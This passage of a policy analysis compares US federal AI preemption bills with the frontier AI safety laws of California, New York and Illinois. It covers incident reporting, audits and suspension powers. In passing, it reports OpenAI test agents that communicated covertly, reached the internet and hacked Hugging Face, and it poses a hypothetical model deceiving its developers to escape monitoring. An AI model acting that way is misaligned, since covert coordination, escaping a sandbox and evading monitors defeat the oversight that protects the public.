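The office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 separately from the preempted laws, as laws that the draft would "federalize". For California, this would have much the same effect as preemption, because the state could enforce the new federal standard but no longer its own statute. A reader who saw only the answer on preempted laws might wrongly conclude that the frontier laws were safe.

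Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also preempt the Texas AI law known as TRAIGA, Colorado's SB 189, and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. The office's list was not meant to be complete, so it doesn't contradict him.

Texas's TRAIGA is his clearest example. It forbids developing an AI system in order to make unlawful deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Because it explicitly names development, it would probably be preempted even under a test based only on its wording. Texas could argue that it regulates AI systems while the federal ban covers only models, but that distinction is weak when the offence lies in how someone built the model. Abuse material would remain illegal under general criminal law, but Texas would lose a way to punish the person who built a tool for making it.

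Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's algorithmic discrimination law, is harder to judge because Bullock does not explain which of its provisions regulate development. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state AI laws put duties on both developers and the companies that use their systems. A court that considered each duty in such a law separately could strike down a requirement that a developer assess a hiring tool before release but keep the requirements for employers who use it.

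### The three subjects in the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan dropped the word "development" from the main ban in H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in three subjects:

- **Transparency:** what a developer discloses, to a state or anyone else, about its handling of catastrophic risks, its test results on those risks, or features of a model that bear on them.
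- **Outside audits:** any assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risks by someone else, including a duty to obtain a certification or registration or to give auditors access to a model.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to a government about safety or security incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

This list doesn't cover most of the other laws that the June draft could have preempted. California could keep requiring summaries of training data under AB 2013, because they don't concern catastrophic risk. Watermark requirements and Texas's ban on building tools for abuse material could also remain in force, because neither requires an audit or a report about catastrophic risk.

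The list may also spare part of SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Publishing the framework is clearly a disclosure, but following it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. On a literal reading, California could no longer make a company publish its framework but could still penalise the company for breaking it. A court might well reject this as artificial, because the duties come as a package and the bill broadly covers obligations "with respect to" each subject. Still, California would have a respectable argument unless the sponsors added the duty to follow a framework to their list.

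The same gap could matter more for future laws. A state ban on releasing any model that failed a specified safety test would not fit any of the three subjects either. Developers would point to one of the bill's savings clauses, which protects state rules on deployment only if they impose no obligations on developers about training, evaluation or release. But this condition only limits an exception to preemption, and a law outside section 9(b) needs no exception. Developers could also argue that a state ban would interfere with the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend dangerous models. The states have the stronger reading of the text, but a legislature could not be confident of winning.

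Incident reporting is the broadest of the three subjects. The clause's title refers to frontier AI, but its text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. A state law requiring developers of medical AI to report errors that injured patients could therefore be preempted, and the bill would not impose a similar duty, since its own reporting rule covers only frontier models. A court might avoid this result by relying on the title or on the examples in the text, such as stolen model weights and loss of control. ARI's Brad Carson worried that courts would apply the clause to laws protecting patients, and the wording gives his concern some support.

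Because the bill's ban protects developers of any size, it could leave some companies that the states now regulate as large with no duty to publish a safety framework. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $700 million in AI spending over three years must publish a framework under state law, because its revenue exceeds the states' $500 million threshold. The bill would remove that duty without imposing a federal one, because the developer's spending is below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

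### Whether "new" obligations include existing ones

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its obligations are not new in the ordinary sense. If "new" means "created after the federal law", the July bill would let states keep the obligations they already impose in the three subjects but not add to them. California could keep SB 53, and the RAISE Act would also survive if the bill became law on March 1, 2027. The outcome for Illinois would be less clear. Its reporting duty would have begun by then, but its framework and audit duties would not start until 2028, so a developer could argue that those duties were still new.

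"New" could also mean "additional to the federal duties", in which case a state could keep a rule that matched the federal one but would lose any rule that went further. Or it could describe laws that create an obligation rather than restate one developers already had. SB 53 would then be preempted, because California created its obligations in 2025.

The sponsors clearly wanted the clause to preempt existing laws, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three as examples of what it is "aimed at". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, praised it for replacing fifty different state approaches with uniform standards, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The verb "enforce" also fits this reading, but it would serve a purpose even if the clause covered only future laws, because it would stop a state from enforcing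 a law passed in defiance of the ban.

A state could reply that the June draft barred states from continuing laws in effect, and that the sponsors removed those words in July and added "new". That change looks like a decision to leave existing laws alone. The sponsors' summary doesn't entirely help them, because it describes the clause as stopping states from "imposing new substantive obligations", which sounds like it refers to the future. Judges who put the text first would also give little weight to a summary from one member's office, which Congress does not vote on.

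The Supreme Court has given mixed guidance on how to read unclear preemption clauses. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), it said that when a clause has more than one plausible meaning, courts ordinarily choose the reading that disfavors preemption. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it declined to presume against preemption where Congress had written an express preemption clause.

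A court would probably adopt the sponsors' reading, because otherwise the clause would leave in force all three frontier laws that prompted it. But a developer that stopped complying with SB 53 as soon as the bill passed would risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a court disagreed. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new" or by stating that the clause applies to laws enacted before and after the federal one.

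The answer would matter for a long time, because nothing in the bill's nine sections makes the preemption expire.

### What the July bill's savings clauses protect

The bill preserves generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". SB 53 does target them, so this clause would not exempt it from preemption. A state could still use its ordinary fraud law against a developer that lied to customers about a model's safety.

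Lawsuits for damages are a little less secure than under the June draft, which expressly protected common-law remedies. The July bill doesn't mention those remedies, and its ban covers any state "requirement". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the same word in a law on medical devices included duties that courts impose by awarding damages, so a developer sued for failing to warn of a catastrophic risk could argue that the claim was preempted. The victim should have the better argument, since negligence law applies to everyone, but the June wording would have avoided the dispute.

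A second clause lets states use consumer protection, civil rights and other laws to regulate people and companies that use or deploy AI systems. California could still penalise an employer for using a model to discriminate, but it couldn't rely on this clause to impose new duties on the model's developer over training or release.

The clause on children is stronger because it has no such limit. A state could require a developer to report every case in which its chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, even though incident reporting is one of the three subjects. ARI's child-safety objection to the June draft is therefore much weaker against the July bill.

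The last clause lets states set rules for the AI systems that their own governments buy and use. California could refuse to buy from any developer that did not publish a safety framework, and Illinois could require an audit. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped a state from using its purchasing power to punish companies that broke federal labor law, but that law had no clause protecting state procurement. States could use the clause to recover some of their influence, though a developer could avoid their rules by not selling to them.

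### How the November outline reverses the rule

Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Suppose Illinois required two audits a year of every large frontier developer. The July bill would block that requirement because it concerns audits. Under the outline, the requirement would survive because it is stricter than the bill, which requires only a yearly compliance audit of most large developers.

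The federal rule would override a weaker state rule. California allows 15 days to report an incident and the July bill allows 72 hours, so if Trahan kept the 72-hour deadline, it would replace California's.

It's less clear whether state duties that match the federal ones would survive. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline matches the July bill's, and Illinois's yearly audit resembles the federal compliance audit. A federal floor normally leaves matching state duties in place, because a company can comply with both. But Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, and the description of the outline mentions only more protective laws. If matching duties survived, New York could sue a developer over a late report even when federal officials chose not to. If matching duties were preempted, many current state duties would lapse, because the sponsors took much of their bill from the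 state laws.

The outline should also help with the company that spends $700 million on AI. A state framework requirement protects the public more than no federal requirement, so New York could presumably keep applying its requirement.

### The main state duties under each text

If "new" includes existing obligations, and if Trahan keeps the July bill's federal duties, the three versions would affect the main state duties as follows:

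| State duty | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three states) | Falls | Falls | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
| Follow the framework (all three) | Falls | Unclear: not plainly a disclosure, audit or report | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
| Publish basic facts about a new model (all three) | Unclear: may count as post-deployment | Unclear: may not concern catastrophic risk | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
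| Summarise risk assessments for a new model (all three) | Falls | Falls | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (all three) | Unclear: depends on when deployment begins | Falls | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
| Report incidents within 15 days (California) | Falls before release, unclear after it | Falls | Falls: the federal deadline is shorter |
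| Report incidents within 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Falls before release, unclear after it | Falls | Unclear: same deadline as the federal duty |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk (all three) | Unclear: may concern a released model | Falls | Survives: broader than the federal rule |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois) | Falls | Falls | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |
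| File ownership and contact details (New York, Illinois) | Survives | Unclear: may count as registration | Unclear: similar to the federal duty |

The state rule on false statements would survive under the outline because the federal version is narrower. The July bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making inaccurate statements or giving a false impression, but only in the reports that accompany new models. The state laws also cover false or misleading statements made elsewhere, and they excuse a developer only if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

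Ownership filings don't describe how a company builds its models, so the June draft would probably not preempt them. The July bill could preempt them because it lists "registration" among the requirements that states may not impose in connection with developing a model. A state could answer that the ban applies only to requirements for reducing catastrophic risk, and that listing shareholders does little to reduce that risk.

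California's and Illinois's protections for employees who report dangers raise separate questions, because they regulate a company as an employer.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act is law. The sponsors introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The House record for the bill showed no further action as of September. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the preemption clause, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

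Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before the end of the year, and Townhall reports that major pieces of the package had cleared committee and were awaiting votes in the full House. Those pieces may not include preemption. DLA Piper counts about a dozen other bipartisan bills within the June draft, on subjects like AI education and fraud, and Congress could pass those without affecting state frontier laws. Townhall also says the package includes the June draft's three-year ban, so it is unclear which preemption clause Obernolte hoped to pass.

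H.R. 9925 will expire if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress and choose which version of the clause to include.

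## Whether the state frontier laws contradict one another

No developer has to break one state frontier law to obey another. The case for replacing these laws would be much stronger if they did conflict in this way. California, New York and Illinois impose mostly the same duties, partly because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on rewriting her state's bill to resemble California's SB 53. The remaining differences mean extra filings, a shorter reporting deadline and, in Illinois, a yearly audit.

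### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the law that takes effect in January. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a serious crime that a model committed on its own. The attorney general could have asked a court to find a model too dangerous and order its developer to stop deploying it. The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, unless the purpose was training, evaluation or legal compliance.

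SB 53 contains no such ban and leaves companies to decide how much their safety frameworks promise.

In the memorandum that accompanied her signature, Hochul objected that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed replacing the whole text with California's exact wording, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She proposed her changes after the technology industry lobbied for a weaker law, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). On December 19 she signed the June text, and lawmakers agreed to amend it the following year.

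The main changes were these:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
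| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write rules | None | The new office may write rules |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

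Hochul signed the amendment 98 days after signing the original, so the June text may technically have been in force for about a week.

Her complaint about specificity had some merit. The June bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk, and a company might have learned which risks counted as unreasonable only after a court ruled against it. But vagueness in one provision does not explain why lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

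The switch from computing costs to revenue changed which companies face the heaviest duties. A startup that spent $300 million training a frontier model but earned $200 million last year would have been a large developer under the June bill. Under the amended law, it must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and the main penalties don't apply to it. The revenue test can also cover companies that the old test would have missed. If chips became cheap enough to train a frontier model for $60 million, the June bill would not have covered a technology giant that trained only that model, but the amended law would treat it as a large developer.

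The June bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million. The amended law has no such provision, so a distilled model apparently counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

The amendments also removed the June bill's broader definition of the incidents that companies must report. Under that bill, a developer would have had to report stolen model weights if the theft clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended law uses California's definition, which covers a theft only if it results in death or injury.

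In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). If the model was large enough to count as a frontier model, the June bill would probably have required a report, because the bill covered a model that acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user" in a way that showed increased risk. Under the wording that California and New York now share, an incident in which nobody was hurt would probably be reportable only if the agents had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls.

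Other amendments strengthened the bill. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Large developers must now send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and smaller frontier developers have some duties for the first time. The law also goes further than SB 53 in its reporting deadline, its ownership filings and the new office's power to write rules.

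The bill's two sponsors want a stronger law. When the Senate passed the bill in June 2025, Gounardes (2025) compared using powerful AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The amendments removed the bill's direct requirement for such safeguards. Gounardes has since introduced two more bills, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*. One would require a yearly independent review of large developers, and the other would have the state set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The second would restore part of what the sponsors gave up, because companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves how much to promise. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, wants companies to give the state more data and favors broader monitoring and testing of models. In September 2026, Hochul avoided a question about whether she regretted the changes, but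 said the law could be stronger and that the state could act in the next session.

### What still differs between the three states

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Her description is accurate for the most important documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and Bullock considers the transparency provisions of all three laws "substantially identical".

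The states differ more in how they supervise companies. California requires incident reports within 15 days, while New York and Illinois require them within 72 hours. The starting points also differ slightly. California counts from discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the time can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its investigators to be certain.

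New York and Illinois require large developers to register, and California does not. In New York, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, according to the text from the New York State Senate. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. New York developers renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or they transfer ownership of the model, and they share the cost of running the new office. Illinois requires a filing every year and charges regulatory fees, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*.

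Only Illinois requires a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report and give state officials the report itself on request.

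The laws may also cover different models. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A model available nationwide would fall under both laws, but an unreleased model that a company built and used only in San Francisco might fall under California's alone.

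Because each state can punish the same failure, the penalties add up. If a large developer missed the incident deadline in all three states and each treated this as a first violation, it could owe up to $3 million in total. A second failure could cost it up to $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California.

### One developer under all three laws

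By 2028, all three laws would apply in full to a developer that has $2 billion in yearly revenue, employs engineers in San Francisco and New York, and sells access to its models in every state.

A company can satisfy all three states with one safety framework that it publishes on its website and keeps up to date. It also needs only one transparency report for each new model.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, employees at an AI company find strong evidence that a model running internally has deceived its developers to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour. New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9, and California by March 21.

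The simplest procedure is to follow the 72-hour rule in all three states. By Thursday morning, the company sends the same report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general. New York requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If investigators learn more the following week, the company can file an amended report in New York and send copies to the other states.

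If the incident also threatened someone's life, the company would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It would still have to send New York the fuller report on Thursday, because the 24-hour warning does not replace it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The company can prepare one quarterly summary of the risks from internal use and submit it separately to each state. New York currently asks for the summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The company could use the same schedule in the other two states. This table shows how much work it can share:

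| Duty | Strictest rule | Work the company can share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Same in all three states | One published document |
| Report on each new model | Same in all three states | One published document |
| Incident report | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | One report, sent to four offices |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months in all three states | One summary, sent to each state |
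| Registration | Every year (Illinois), with detailed ownership lists (New York) | Mostly the same information, but separate filings |
| Independent audit | Every year (Illinois) | None, because only Illinois requires it |

Registration is routine work for a company of this size. The audit will take more effort, because an outsider has to examine the developer's records and test its claims. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections also require separate procedures for employees.

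By following the strictest rules, the company sends California its first report twelve days before the deadline, and that report may contain mistakes that a longer investigation would have avoided. But the company has to prepare the same report for New York and Illinois anyway, so sending it to California early takes almost no extra work.

### Whether one duty rules out another

Laws can differ without contradicting each other. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules let Florida growers sell avocados that California rejected for containing too little oil. The Supreme Court found that growers could comply with both standards by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. That case concerned federal and state law, but the same test, whether it is possible to comply with both, is useful for comparing two state laws. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has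 also met a 15-day deadline.

The main duties in the three frontier laws all pass this test. No state forbids the audit that Illinois requires, and California doesn't penalise a company for disclosing its owners to New York. Two laws would contradict each other if, for example, one state ordered developers to publish full instructions for a dangerous biological test and another made publication illegal. The present laws avoid this problem by letting developers redact information to protect public safety. New York also permits any redaction a developer needs "to comply with any federal or state law", which would help if another state later prohibited a disclosure.

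The states could still interpret their shared wording differently. All three require a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but California might consider an update minor while New York considers it substantial. The developer could avoid the problem by publishing a report whenever any of the states would expect one.

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. Companies can follow one set of procedures, but the strictest state sets them. New York's 72-hour deadline will probably become normal practice for developers that serve the whole country. This supports the Reason Foundation's complaint about the power of large states, but it isn't evidence that their laws conflict.

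### Whether new rules could pull the laws apart

Industry can reply that the laws are similar now but may diverge, because New York can add requirements without passing another statute. Its new office, DIGIT, can write regulations to implement the RAISE Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this rulemaking power broad. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, says parts of the law are a "marked departure" from California's.

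The concern is reasonable because DIGIT could require developers to file follow-up reports after an incident or submit their frameworks directly to the state. New York has also opened a research center at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the reviewers repeatedly asked for a particular test, companies might feel obliged to add it even without a formal rule.

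But these additions would create more work for developers without preventing them from obeying the other states' laws. If DIGIT required a follow-up report 30 days after each incident, a company could write it for New York and send copies to California and Illinois. If DIGIT specified a format for safety frameworks, the company could use that format for its single public framework. A problem would arise only if another state required a different format, and neither California nor Illinois is well placed to do that by regulation. SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, and Bullock notes that the Illinois law grants no explicit rulemaking authority.

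The extent of DIGIT's power is also unclear. Bullock thinks New York could in theory use DIGIT to demand more informative frameworks, but he expects practical and constitutional limits on how closely a state financial regulator can supervise software companies in California. Gounardes's bill on minimum standards suggests that he, too, doubts the present law is enough, or at least doesn't want to depend on DIGIT to act.

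New legislation is more likely than rulemaking to make the state laws diverge. In September 2026, Hochul said New York could next consider "AI kill switches", which shut down an AI system in an emergency (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*). Clark also describes a new bill, the TERMINATOR Act, that would make several significant additions to the state's AI safeguards. Hochul plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). So her earlier wish for a "unified benchmark" may not stop New York from moving ahead of California.

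A kill switch requirement would affect how a company builds and runs its systems, not only what it reports. Even so, if New York required a company to be able to shut down a model within an hour and Illinois within ten minutes, a ten-minute switch would satisfy both. The laws would contradict each other only if one state forbade a safeguard that another required, which seems unlikely because they all aim to prevent the same disasters.

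Duplicate audits are a more realistic worry than contradictory laws. If Gounardes's bill on independent reviews became law, New York could avoid duplication by accepting an Illinois audit that covered the same questions.

States could also share information. New York's law already allows DIGIT to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel. Developers would still have to file in each state unless California and Illinois agreed to accept reports forwarded from New York. If they did, one incident report could satisfy all three states without action by Congress.

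## Whether a federal standard would be stronger than the state laws

As written, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than any of the state laws. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license auditors to judge the largest developers, and the Secretary could suspend a dangerous model. No state has the power to license such auditors or suspend a model. But nearly all of this depends on federal officials who might do the work slowly, badly or not at all, whereas California's simpler law is already in force.

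The June draft is weaker, partly because it would expire. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire a licensed auditor. Both duties would lapse three years after enactment, so they would apply for only two years. The July bill has no expiry date.

### Which developers each law covers

The state laws place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The June draft uses the same threshold, but it also exempts companies with $50 million or less in revenue from all its frontier rules. The July bill measures company size by total revenue and AI spending over three years.

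Under the state laws, a startup that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI only has to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents. The June draft would probably not cover it, since its revenue averages $20 million a year. The July bill would treat it as a large developer, so it would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. The July bill's result seems right, because a company's AI spending is a better indicator than its sales of how dangerous its next model might be. But a company with high sales and modest AI spending could escape duties under the bill that it now has under state law.

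The July bill's top tier covers developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, which average about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. That accurately describes the framework and audit duties, but every frontier developer, however small, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to. The states impose similar duties on small developers but exempt them from the main penalties, so the federal bill would be tougher than California's law on a small company with a frontier model.

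### Minimum content for safety frameworks

Bullock thinks the power to write rules is perhaps the most important advantage of a federal law, because under SB 53 a company such as xAI can cover every required topic and still reveal almost nothing.

A federal rule could fix this by, for example, requiring each developer to name the tests it uses for bioweapons risk and the result that would make it delay a release. A company that wrote only that it "regularly evaluates its models" would not comply. The June draft would have allowed Commerce to write such rules but not required it to. The July bill orders the new Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements within 180 days and to review them every year.

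The July text has a gap, however. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but section 4, which contains the duty to publish a framework, doesn't mention those requirements. The main fines apply to violations of section 4. A developer with a poor framework could argue that it had covered every topic in section 4 and that the government had no power to fine it for ignoring the minimum requirements. A court might reject that argument because it would leave the requirements with little purpose. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one cross-reference.

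The July bill's list of topics is also shorter than the states' lists. It omits how a developer manages the risks of using a model internally, which the June draft included. Neither federal text has a separate item on the safeguards a developer applies when a model crosses a risk threshold, although both refer to reviewing "such mitigation" as if an earlier item had covered it. The Under Secretary could add both topics by regulation, but without that regulation, a framework could satisfy the federal list with less information than SB 53 requires.

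### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and developers will choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients "the least hassle and difficulty". The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but he considers those requirements too vague to prevent this. Illinois has no explicit power to write more detailed ones. Developers' main reason not to hire a lenient auditor would be the fear of a lawsuit after a disaster.

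His argument is persuasive, but it also applies to part of the July bill. The bill describes its yearly compliance audit in nearly the same vague terms as the Illinois law, and nobody would license the auditors. The developer couldn't make the fee depend on the result, but it could still hire a different auditor the following year.

Only the largest developers would also need a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO). An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. If models an IVO had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO would therefore have a commercial reason to be strict, which an Illinois auditor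 may lack. Developers would still choose among the licensed firms, so IVOs would still face some pressure to be lenient.

Both federal texts also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This removes the fear of lawsuits that Bullock sees as the main discipline on Illinois auditors. Few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them, so the protection has a practical purpose. But it makes the public depend heavily on Commerce to police the auditors.

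States could license auditors too, but at least one has considered it and put it off. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, early versions of a Virginia bill would have set up a licensing system, while the version the legislature enacted only called for a study. This gives Bullock's view some support.

### The test of an acceptable risk

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its framework. The biggest difference in substance between the federal and state standards is that an IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which no state law requires anyone to do.

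The July bill treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. A $5 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million in expected losses, a hundred times its cost. Read literally, the test doesn't require that safeguard, because the model passes without it.

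A better test would be whether a further precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, as courts often consider in negligence cases. But even a weak test of adequacy is stricter than SB 53, under which a developer could release the same model without any outsider having to ask whether the risk was worth taking.

### After a bad audit

Bullock criticised the June draft because it would let a developer hire an auditor, hand over its records, receive a terrible report and then do very little about it. He noted that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix this. The July bill improves the procedure but leaves much of the problem in place.

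If an IVO reports on March 1 that a very large developer's safeguards against bioweapons misuse are inadequate, the developer must reply by March 15, describing the steps it has taken or intends to take. Within a week of the reply, the IVO must give its opinion on whether those steps are enough. By March 31, the developer must send the findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

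If the developer rejects most of the advice, it has not clearly broken the law. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access, skipping a required report or misrepresenting the facts, but not for refusing to correct a weakness. The Under Secretary could order another assessment. Customers and investors might react to the published summary, and a victim's lawyer could use it to show that the developer knew of the danger.

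A much stronger remedy would apply only if the danger were imminent. The IVO would then have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals if the Secretary made new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a developer couldn't escape it by slightly changing and renaming the model.

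None of the three state laws lets an official suspend a frontier model, so the July bill's suspension power alone is a strong reason to think the bill goes further. But most audits that find problems would probably reveal weaknesses that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. The simplest solution in those cases would be to fine a developer that refuses to make a reasonable correction and doesn't offer an equally safe alternative.

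The Under Secretary might achieve something similar through a regulation requiring every framework to include a promise to correct serious weaknesses. A developer that broke the promise would violate its duty to comply with the framework. Developers would probably challenge such a rule, and they could cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which calls the bill's rulemaking power "narrow". Bullock warned in June that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that fill gaps in this way.

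### What the public would see

Both federal texts exempt IVO reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. The exemption matters much more in the June draft, which doesn't require developers to publish the reports. CAISI would have released only summaries of its overall findings, so customers might never have learned which company had failed its audit.

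The July bill would require developers to publish redacted reports, while Illinois requires them to publish only a summary. Under the bill, federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought excessive, but journalists and researchers could not. The states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the secrecy of those reports under the bill is not a reason to prefer the state laws.

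The June draft has a more serious confidentiality problem. Its section on CAISI would bar any government from using information that a company provides to CAISI under that section to regulate the activity the information concerns. The same section makes CAISI responsible for reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement, so a developer could argue that the government could not fine it based on its own audit. The government would answer that CAISI receives the audits under a different section, and it might well win. The sponsors left the restriction out of the July bill.

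### Whether Commerce could do the work

Bullock argues that even on its best day, the Illinois government has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for complex regulation.

Bullock was writing about the June draft, which authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, let the office charge fees to auditors and large developers, and exempted it from ordinary federal pay rules when hiring technical staff. The July bill has no dedicated budget and lets the new Under Secretary charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers, so his point about capacity is weaker when applied to that bill.

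The new office would also have only 180 days to write rules on frameworks, auditor licensing and model updates, with a public comment period for each. That would be hard even for an experienced agency, and this one would have to hire its staff at the same time.

An unwilling Commerce Department could do more damage than a slow one. Bullock has already questioned whether Secretary Lutnick would make the law a priority. Under the July bill, the largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to a firm that could take on the work. If the Under Secretary never granted a licence, they would never have to hire one. An official who wanted to delay could find plenty of reasons, because an applicant must show that every part of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safeguards. The field is so new that even a conscientious official might struggle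 to find a firm that meets this standard.

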